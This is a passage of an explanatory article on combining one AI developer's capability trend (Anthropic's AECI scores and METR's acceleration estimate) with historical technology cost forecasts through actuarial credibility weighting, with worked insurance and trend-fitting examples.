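# Combining a developer's capability trend with historical technology forecasts by credibility weighting

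## What credibility weighting is and the forecasting problem it addresses

Credibility weighting is a method from insurance mathematics for combining two estimates of the same quantity by taking their weighted average. One estimate comes from the case at hand, so it is relevant but rests on little data. The other comes from a larger group of broadly similar cases, which may not fit the case at hand. Insurers have set premiums this way for about a century. The same method can help a forecaster estimate how fast one AI developer's models will improve by combining the developer's short record with the much longer record of how earlier technologies progressed.

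The first record can be short, as it is for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. According to company figures in a reader's comment under the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, a straight line through eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Two later models landed above that line, Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.0 point and Claude Mythos Preview by 5.8 points, which is about five months of progress at the old pace.

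Eight points are too few to show whether the growth rate (the yearly rise in the capability measure) is still 13.6 or has gone up, and better access doesn't necessarily help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation with high access to the company, describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. Its headline result, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic develops AI around twice as quickly as it did a year ago. Outsiders usually have less evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

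Forecasters usually extend the line anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, lists trend extrapolation among its methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates the trend for frontier models as a whole. It projects a gain of 0.55 units a year on its own capability scale, or about 1.65 units over three years. The paper calls this naive, since the line contains no information about what drives the trend. Growth in computing power could slow, or AI could start speeding up AI research.

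Earlier technologies offer many more cases, some of them with decades of data, but their relevance is doubtful. Nobody knows in advance how much the history of solar panels or computer chips reveals about Claude. Credibility weighting lets the forecaster use both records without choosing between them:

forecast = Z × developer trend + (1 − Z) × reference mean

- The developer trend, b, is the growth rate estimated from one developer's own successive models.
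- The reference mean, m, is the average growth rate in a reference class, a set of past technologies chosen as a guide to the present case.
- The credibility weight, Z, is the share of the forecast, from 0 to 1, that goes to the developer trend.

Z = 1 gives simple extrapolation, while Z = 0 relies entirely on history. With a trend of 13.6 points a year and invented values of 9 for the reference mean and 0.7 for Z, the forecast would be 12.2 points a year.

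Two quantities determine Z. The first is the sampling variance, s², which is the squared standard error of the developer trend. A noisier trend gets a lower Z. The second is the between-member variance, τ², which measures how much the true growth rates in the reference class differ from one another. If past technologies all grew at nearly the same rate, their average is a good guide and Z should be low. The more their rates differed, the less reliable the average is as a guide to any one of them, and the higher Z should be. Venter warns in *Credibility* that talk of "the credibility of the data" is misleading because the right weight depends partly on what the forecaster is weighing the data against, so the same eight models deserve different weights when compared with different reference classes.

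### A policyholder with three years of claims

In a simple example from the textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, an insurer covers a population whose true claim rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 claim a year, so the group average is 0.5. One policyholder made three claims in the past three years.

That customer's own record averages 1 claim a year, but the number of claims depends partly on luck. Under the chapter's assumption that claims follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, a customer with a true rate of only 0.6 claims a year has about a 27% chance of making three or more claims in three years. Charging for 1 claim a year would treat any bad luck in that record as permanent, while charging for 0.5 would ignore the record.

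The least-squares weight for n years of data is Z = n / (n + K), where K is the typical variance of one customer's yearly claims divided by the variance of true rates between customers. In this population the two variances are 0.5 and 1/12, so K = 6 and three years of data give Z = 3/9, or one third. The insurer should therefore expect ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.67 claims next year. The weight on the customer's own record would be two thirds with twelve years of data and 0.91 with sixty.

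In the AI problem, s² corresponds to the variance of yearly claims divided by the number of years, and τ² corresponds to the variance between customers.

### Trading a little bias for less variance

One third is the weight that minimises mean squared error, the average squared gap between an estimate and the truth. Squaring makes one large miss cost more than several small ones. It also splits the error into two parts:

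mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average estimate would be from the truth if the same three years could be rerun many times. Variance is how much the estimate would change from one rerun to the next. The customer's own average has no bias, but it varies a lot because it uses only three years of data. The group mean is the same in every rerun, so it is always wrong by the same amount.

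The figures below follow from the chapter's assumptions, though the chapter doesn't calculate them. They are for a customer whose true rate is 0.8, except in the last column, which averages over every customer in the population.

| Estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error at a true rate of 0.8 | Mean squared error over all customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.167 |
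| Group mean | −0.30 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Blend, Z = ⅓ | −0.20 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.056 |

The blend is deliberately biased. For this customer it averages 0.6, which is 0.2 too low and adds 0.04 to the squared error. But giving the customer's record a weight of one third cuts the variance to a ninth of the unbiased estimate's, and the total squared error to about a quarter.

This advantage holds across the population but can fail for an individual. If a customer's true rate is below 1/6, their own average is more accurate than the credibility-weighted estimate, which is pulled too far towards 0.5. An insurer with thousands of customers can accept less accurate estimates for some of them because the estimates are more accurate overall. A forecaster with a single developer has no other cases to offset the error, so a badly matched reference class is dangerous.

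### From stable premiums to least squares

In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* (1914), Mowbray examined how much data an insurer needs before it can trust a workers' compensation premium. He called a premium dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen distance of the true figure, a criterion actuaries used before mean squared error. He used hypothetical accident rates and required a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true figure. Under those assumptions, an insurer needed data on 4,605 workers for temporary disability and 448,264 for fatal accidents, which are far rarer.

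This idea grew into the "limited fluctuation" rule. The actuary chooses a tolerance and a probability, then calculates how many claims are needed for the observed figure to fall within that tolerance of its expected value with that probability. Data with at least that many claims get full credibility, Z = 1. *Credibility* (Mahler and Dean, 2001) gives 1,082 claims as a common standard, for a 90% chance of being within 5%. A smaller sample gets a weight equal to the square root of its share of the standard, so 270 claims get a weight of about one half.

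Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* took a different approach in 1918, describing the task as "striking a balance" between the experience of the class and that of the individual risk. A machine shop with no record should pay the average rate for machine shops, while a large one with a long record should pay mostly according to that record. Whitney also saw that the balance depends on how much the members of the class differ. If every machine shop were typical, any gap between one shop's accidents and the class average would be due to chance, and the insurer should ignore it. His formula already had the modern form, expected claims divided by the sum of expected claims and a constant K. But he thought it impossible in practice to measure the spread within each class, so K remained a matter of judgment.

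Venter credits Arthur Bailey with establishing the least-squares approach in 1945. Actuaries now cite Hans Bühlmann's version, which he presented at a colloquium in Lucerne and published in 1967. *Experience Rating and Credibility* (Buhlmann, 1965) considers only estimates of the form "a constant plus a multiple of the observed average" and finds the constant and multiple with the smallest expected squared error. The error is the sum of a part due to noise in the individual record and a part due to real differences between risks. Minimising it gives a multiple of n / (n + K), whatever the distributions of the noise and the differences. This is useful for technology forecasting because nobody knows the distribution of growth rates.

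Restricting the estimate to a simple weighted average loses some accuracy. For the customer with three claims, a full Bayesian calculation on the same assumptions gives about 0.70, against 0.67 from the credibility formula. But the Bayesian calculation needs the entire distribution of true rates, while the formula needs only a mean and two variances. Bühlmann noted that nobody had yet worked on how to estimate those variances from data. Venter reports that Bühlmann and Erwin Straub discussed a method in 1970.

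### Why a stable record is not enough to set the weight

The limited fluctuation rule depends on the size and scatter of the individual data, plus a chosen tolerance and probability. It does not account for how well the group rate fits the individual. *Loss Models*, a standard actuarial textbook, objects that the group rate is usually an estimate too, and that the reliability of the individual record matters only relative to that of the group rate.

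In a second example from *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, the two rules give very different weights to the same data. A small employer has 30 observations of dental costs, averaging $593. The limited fluctuation rule requires 123 observations for full credibility, so these 30 get a weight of 0.49. If the employer belongs to a population of four groups whose true average costs range from $400 to $800, the groups differ so much that the overall average is a poor guide to any one of them, and the least-squares weight is 0.92.

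By the chapter's figures, blending with the older rule's weight is considerably less accurate than not blending at all. If the insurer blends the employer's record with the true average of the four groups, $606, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about $75 with the older rule's weight and $40 with the least-squares weight. Using the employer's record alone gives an error of $42.

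The older rule can also err in the other direction. Suppose the groups' true costs differed by a standard deviation of only $10 and nothing else changed. The least-squares weight would drop to 0.05, because the group average would be a very good estimate. The older rule would still give 0.49, and its typical error would be about $21, compared with $10 for the least-squares weight.

The older rule sets Z without regard to the group figure. Venter considers this both a weakness and a strength, since it makes the calculation simple and leaves fewer quantities to estimate. Insurers may also have good reasons to want premiums that don't change sharply from year to year. Neither advantage helps a capability forecaster much. Applied to eight Claude models, a stability rule would give the same Z whether the reference class was other AI developers or steam engines.

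### What insurance has established and what the AI application adds

The weighted-average formula is well established in actuarial practice. The least-squares Z has been proven to minimise mean squared error among such weighted averages, provided the mean and variances used are correct. Actuaries also have standard methods for estimating the variances from a portfolio of policyholders. Venter mentions extensions to trends and regressions, which are closer to what a forecaster needs than a plain average of claims.

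Applying credibility theory to an AI developer's trend means replacing the policyholder with the developer, the claim rate with a growth rate, and the insurance class with a set of past technologies. No published study appears to have done this. The individual parts are established, but credibility theory's record in insurance is not evidence that this combination forecasts AI well.

Some of the assumptions behind credibility weighting suit forecasts of a single developer less well than they suit insurance. The basic theory treats the policyholder as a random draw from the class, but Anthropic was not drawn at random from a list of technologies. The theory also assumes that one year's luck is independent of the next, although successive models from one company share data, methods and staff. Finally, it assumes a constant underlying rate, which is in dispute if AI is now speeding up AI research.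 Bühlmann recognized this last limitation in 1965, when he suggested that actuaries study risks whose underlying rate follows a trend. Insurers can also check their weights against thousands of policies every year, while the forecaster of a single developer must wait for one new growth rate.

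## Measuring one developer's growth rate and its error

The forecast uses two inputs from a developer's own record, the trend b and its sampling variance s². To estimate them, the forecaster chooses a measure of capability, keeps only the models that advanced the developer's frontier, and fits a straight line to their scores against their release dates. The slope of the line is b, and s² measures the uncertainty in that slope. The choice of measure and models can change the results more than the arithmetic does.

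### Choosing the measure and the models

A good measure of capability shows steady progress as a straight line. On other measures, a bend in the line may reflect only the scale, not a change in the rate of progress. The Epoch index and Anthropic's AECI roughly meet this test. So does the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Capability scores also track log time horizons fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight-line fit between the two explained 85% of the variation.

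Neither scale is perfectly even. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A developer whose models crossed the easy stretch halfway through the record would seem to speed up and then slow down, even if nothing had changed in its research.

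Benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would change the level of the trend line but not the growth rate. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, which does affect the growth rate. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether to forecast performance on benchmarks or on actual work.

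To choose which models to include, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which introduced the AECI, takes the best-scoring configuration of each model and drops any model that doesn't beat the previous best. Without this filter, a small, cheap model released late in the period would pull the trend line down. But the filter leaves few points, and it favours models that scored high by luck, since those that scored low by luck are dropped.

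Even dating a model involves a choice. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published the system card six weeks later, on April 7. The gap hardly matters over a record of several years, but it is more than a tenth of the record's last year.

### Fitting the line

With scores y and release dates t, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

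where t̄ and ȳ are the average date and the average score. Its sampling variance is

s² = residual variance / Σ(t − t̄)²

The residual variance measures how widely the models scatter around the line. It is the sum of their squared gaps from the line, divided by the number of models minus two.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists scores for six Claude models, each better than the last, but doesn't fit a line for Anthropic alone. The fit below uses those scores and the models' public release dates.

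| Model | Release | Score | Fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | July 2023 | 1.40 | 1.38 | +0.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 | 1.69 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 1.83 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 1.97 | 2.00 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 | 2.16 | +0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.26 | 2.28 | −0.02 |

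The slope is 0.48 units a year. The residual variance is 0.00146 and the squared deviations of the dates add up to 2.32, so s² = 0.00063 and the standard error is 0.025, about 5% of the slope. The 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.55, using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are six models. The paper's trend for the frontier as a whole is 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

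A forecaster who suspects that the growth rate has changed will want to use only the latest models, but this makes the estimate much less precise. The last three Claude models in the table give a similar slope, 0.52, but a standard error of 0.16, six times as large. Most of the increase comes from the shorter period. The squared deviations of the dates fall from 2.32 to 0.17, because they depend on the square of the time covered. For evenly spaced releases with the same scatter, doubling the time covered halves the standard error, while using 16 models instead of 8 over the same period cuts it by only a quarter.

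The newest model's score also has a disproportionate effect on the slope. An error of 0.1 in Claude Opus 4's score would change the slope by 0.035, which is more than the slope's standard error. The same error in the June 2024 score would change it by 0.005. The newest model's score is usually the least certain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to test it properly.

The formula also misses any error that tilts the whole line, because it estimates error only from the scatter of points around the line. If a set of benchmarks slightly overstates the capability of recent models but not older ones, the points will still lie close to a line, giving a small s² and the wrong slope. A forecaster should therefore be suspicious of a standard error of 5% from six points.

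### Why to blend rates and not doubling times

Writers on AI progress often quote doubling times. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. A forecaster might want to give the two figures equal weight.

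Doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months average 5.3 months. They correspond to 3.33 and 1.71 doublings a year, which average 2.52 doublings a year, or one every 4.75 months. Over two years, averaging the yearly rates gives about 33-fold growth, compared with 23-fold from averaging the doubling times.

The 33-fold figure is the consistent one. Over two years, the faster trend alone would multiply the horizon by about 102 and the slower one by about 10.8. The 33-fold figure is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth is a straight line. Averaging the doubling times gives too low a multiple whatever the weights, because a weighted average of two different doubling times is always longer than the doubling time of the averaged rate.

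Uncertainty is also hard to summarize in doubling times. A trend of 1 doubling a year with a standard error of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 2 doublings a year, which corresponds to doubling times from six months to infinity. No sensible variance describes that range. The credibility formula uses a variance for both the developer trend and the reference class, so the forecaster should convert both to growth rates before blending them, then convert the result back if readers prefer doubling times.

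### How Anthropic builds the AECI

The AECI rests on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates how able the candidates are and how hard the questions are at the same time, from the pattern of results. Here the candidates are AI models and the questions are whole benchmarks. In the version that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, which Anthropic adapted,

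expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. This can put two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models and benchmarks connect them.

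Anthropic fits about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Only a small number of models and evaluations appear in both sets of data and link them, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. This weak link may matter less for the growth rate, because an error that raised every Claude model's score by the same amount would not change the slope.

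Errors at the top of the scale are more worrying. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic calls its error bars "quite large". Anthropic calculates error bars by refitting the model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This captures some of the uncertainty about which benchmarks to use, but probably too little, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the results of such refits vary only half as much as estimates from freshly drawn sets of benchmarks would. If the AECI behaves like an average, its error bars should be about twice as long.

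Even then, the refits draw on the same pool of benchmarks. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. Epoch has since changed its public index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

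The refits are more useful for estimating the error in the growth rate than for putting error bars on single models. A forecaster with access to them could fit a trend line to each of the 100 refits and measure the spread of the slopes, scaled up to account for the overlap between refits. This would capture some of the errors that tilt the trend line and that the ordinary formula misses, because a benchmark that overstates the capability of all recent models would be missing from some refits, and their slopes would not include the tilt it causes.

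Having so few frontier models is the biggest problem when Anthropic tests for acceleration. It picks a break date, fits one line before it and another after it, and divides the late slope by the early one. In April 2026 it tried three break dates, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the last break date, the late line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which may have been a one-time jump.

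*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ran a similar test, with the break date estimated from the data, on simulated records that contained no acceleration. The test falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The paper recommends the test for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

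By autumn there were more models, and an outside team was examining them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

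METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's headline estimate, which also drew on other evidence, was that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, but METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

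One of those choices is whether to count Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the ratio at about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone are consistent with Mythos Preview being a single step up on an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out.

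METR's ratio of 1.9 also depends on the choice of baseline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already found a break in the trend for frontier models overall in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's earlier period starts a month before that break, so the ratio compares Anthropic's last year with a period that was already fast by historical standards. A longer baseline might have produced a higher ratio.

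The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, a result also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were too low, the 1.9 would partly reflect a low starting point. The 1.9 would still be valid for Anthropic if the gap came from benchmark tuning, because the distortion would be in the other developers' scores. A forecast about Anthropic should start from the Anthropic-only figure, but the 1.4 is a reason to widen its error range.

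Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't recompute the slope or its error from the full data. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

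The size of the error also matters for safety policy, because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research caused it, as a warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. A measurement this noisy cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

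### Turning an interval into a standard error

Published results usually come as intervals, while the credibility formula needs a variance. For a ratio like METR's, the conversion works better on a logarithmic scale. There, a halving and a doubling are the same distance from no change, and the interval can't stretch below zero. A 95% interval from L to U covers about 3.92 standard errors, so

standard error = (ln U − ln L) / 3.92

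For METR's 1.5 to 2.8, this gives (1.03 − 0.41) / 3.92 = 0.16, which means the estimate is typically off by about 17%. METR's interval still extends further above the estimate than below it on the log scale (0.39 against 0.24), but it is closer to symmetrical than in the raw figures.

This 0.16 covers only the noise in the data, assuming METR chose the right models, dates and benchmarks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when those choices change, and the forecaster doesn't know which choices are right. The error of b has to include both the noise and the uncertainty about these choices.

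Adding the range takes an assumption about the values inside it. If all of them are equally likely on the log scale, their standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12, or (1.06 − 0.10) / 3.46 = 0.28. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is

√(0.16² + 0.28²) = 0.32

Including the analysis choices doubles the standard error and raises s² about fourfold, from 0.025 to 0.104. The 95% interval around 1.9 then runs from about 1.0 to 3.6. The estimate is only two standard errors above no acceleration, down from a seemingly conclusive four with sampling noise alone.

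The 0.32 is rough. Some of the spread between analyses is sampling noise that has already been counted, because choosing different models also changes the sample, and this double counting makes the total too high. METR can only have tried some of the possible choices, however, which pushes the total the other way. The result fits METR's own judgment. If we guess that "not surprised by 1.3 or 3" means an 80% interval, the same conversion with 2.56 in place of 3.92 gives 0.33. Where researchers publish the result of every analysis they ran, the standard deviation of those results should replace the equal-likelihood assumption.

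To get a growth rate, the forecaster multiplies the ratio by the rate in METR's own earlier period. The previous section's 13.6 AECI points a year isn't quite the right baseline, because that line includes Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after October 2025, and so may already reflect some of the acceleration. If 13.6 were the right baseline, Anthropic's current rate would be about 26 points a year, with a standard error of roughly 26 × 0.32 = 8.

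### What new tasks did to METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of tasks can matter even when the researchers, the method and most of the models stay the same. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks. The number that would take a human eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

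Over the full period since 2019 the trend didn't move, at 196 days per doubling, although METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023. The recent trend moved a good deal:

| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Doublings a year, old | Doublings a year, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.4 | 4.1 |

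METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new tasks. The doubling time fell by about 20%, but the growth rate rose by 26%, which is one more reason to work in rates.

Scatter around a line can't reveal this kind of tilt. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the period, fell by 57% and 35%, while the estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, near the end, rose by 55% and 11%. METR's old interval for the trend since 2023, 129 to 211 days, implies a standard error of 0.28 doublings a year. Changing the tasks moved the estimate by 0.58 doublings a year, about two standard errors. METR points out that its intervals describe an entirely new draw of tasks, but the two collections overlap heavily, so the estimate should have moved less than it would with a new draw. It concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty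 and so measure a slightly different trend.

The added long tasks made individual estimates tighter. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was much less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the collection. On a log scale the standard error is 0.64, so the true figure could easily be half or double the estimate. Opus 4.6 also had the most influence on the slope because it was the latest point on the line.

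### Google DeepMind's steady index

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has an internal index. It reported in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that the index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon did score above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

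The contrast with METR's 1.9 for Anthropic may reflect a real difference in the companies' speed of progress, but it may also come from different benchmarks and different ways of handling a new model that scored above the earlier trend. In April, Anthropic fitted a second slope through Mythos Preview and reported a bend of uncertain size, while Google DeepMind kept its single trend and explained the exception. If Google DeepMind had also fitted a second slope, its newest model's high score would have raised it. Fitting a single line to Anthropic's data would have counted much of the acceleration as scatter, giving a lower b and a larger s². A forecaster who compares the two developers should fit the same kind of line to both.

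## Building a reference class from past technology forecasts

The reference mean m and the between-member variance τ² come from cases other than the developer. A forecaster can collect the growth rates of earlier technologies or the errors of earlier forecasts. The two lists are useful for different purposes.

### Typical rates and typical errors

A reference class of growth rates records how much each technology in it actually improved per year. The mean is the typical rate, and the spread shows how much the rates varied. Someone who knew only that a new technology belonged to the class would forecast the mean.

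In a reference class of forecast errors, each member is a past forecast with a known outcome, and its entry is

error = ln(realised growth / forecast growth)

The error is positive if progress was faster than forecast and negative if it was slower. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress. That is an error of ln 0.65, or about −0.43.

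The mean of these errors is a forecasting method's bias, and the spread measures how far individual forecasts missed after removing that bias. If past straight-line forecasts had a mean error of −0.1, a forecaster would multiply a new straight-line forecast by 0.90. Because the error class contains only ratios, it can correct an existing forecast but can't supply a growth rate. The forecast must also come from the same method as the errors, so an expert panel's errors can't be used to correct a trend line.

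Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied this idea to infrastructure under the name "reference class forecasting". Planners estimate the cost of, say, a new railway in the usual way, then look up how far the final costs of earlier railways exceeded their estimates. If the typical overrun was 40%, they add 40%. To limit the risk of going over budget to one in five, they instead add the overrun that one in five earlier railways exceeded. They don't need to predict what will go wrong. But adding the typical overrun works only if past estimates mostly erred in the same direction, as construction budgets do because they are usually too low. The records below show no such consistent bias in technology forecasts.

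The error class has a big practical advantage: it can include technologies other than AI, because a ratio of two growth rates has no units. Solar panels have no AECI score, so a forecaster can't average solar's growth rate with Claude's 13.6 points a year. But the forecaster can check how often solar and other technologies kept to their earlier trends, provided each is measured on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. A class of growth rates in AECI points could include only other AI developers.

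The logarithm of the ratio of realised to forecast growth is minus infinity for a technology that stalled and undefined for one that got worse. Dropping these cases would bias the reference class towards technologies that succeeded. It's better to use the percentage error, which is −100% for a complete stall, or to choose a floor for the ratio before looking at the data.

### How fast earlier technologies improved

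Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. They report the average yearly change in the logarithm of each technology's cost. The averages and standard deviations below are calculated from those figures, with falling costs counted as improvement.

| Reference class | Members | Average improvement a year (log cost) | Standard deviation |
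|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 66 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Those with a statistically clear improvement | 53 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| The same, without hardware and DNA sequencing | 48 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Hardware only | 4 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

An improvement of 0.11 means costs fell by about 10% a year, and 0.47 means about 37%. Of the 53 improving technologies, 48 are chemicals, energy sources and household goods that improved slowly and at similar rates. The other five are transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, and they raise the average improvement from 0.06 to 0.11.

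Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster did so more erratically. The standard deviation of a technology's yearly changes was about 0.02 plus three quarters of its growth rate. A miss of 5 percentage points would therefore be large for polystyrene but trivial for memory chips, which is a good reason to measure forecast errors as ratios.

### How well trend lines predicted costs

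A hindcast is a forecast made for a past date using only the data available then. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law, in which cost depends on the total number of units ever made, was the most accurate. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

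The errors grew faster than linearly with the forecasting horizon, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 a year. Using prices up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two leading laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster with hindcasts from both should therefore treat them as roughly one record.

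Farmer and Lafond explain why the errors grow. They extend the average rate of the last n yearly changes from the latest observed cost. If each year brings an independent random shock with variance v², then the expected squared error h years ahead is

v² × (h + h²/n)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which adds more to the forecast error the further the forecaster extends the trend. With five yearly changes, the typical error is five times as large after ten years as after one. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the typical ten-year error is about a quarter smaller.

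In more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, errors grew with the horizon in this way. Squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs. Errors also shrank as the record used for forecasting got longer, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record that enough technologies had. This is evidence that growth rates were fairly stable, since older data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had kept changing.

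The formula has a different consequence for someone who wants a growth rate. Dividing by h² turns the error in total progress into the error in average yearly growth:

v² × (1/h + 1/n)

The typical error in a forecast of the average yearly growth rate falls as the horizon gets longer, because good and bad years partly cancel out. If the trend is estimated from five yearly changes with standard deviation v, the typical error is about 1.1v for the next year and 0.55v for the next ten. A reference class of ten-year errors would therefore make one-year growth look about twice as predictable as it is.

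Farmer and Lafond found no statistically clear bias in either direction for horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. For an AI forecast of one or two years, these hindcasts give no reason to shift a trend line up or down, but they justify wide error bars.

### Why solar forecasts were too gloomy and hydrogen forecasts too hopeful

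Recent forecasts of energy costs have mostly underestimated progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng and colleagues compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from models, which were versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six.

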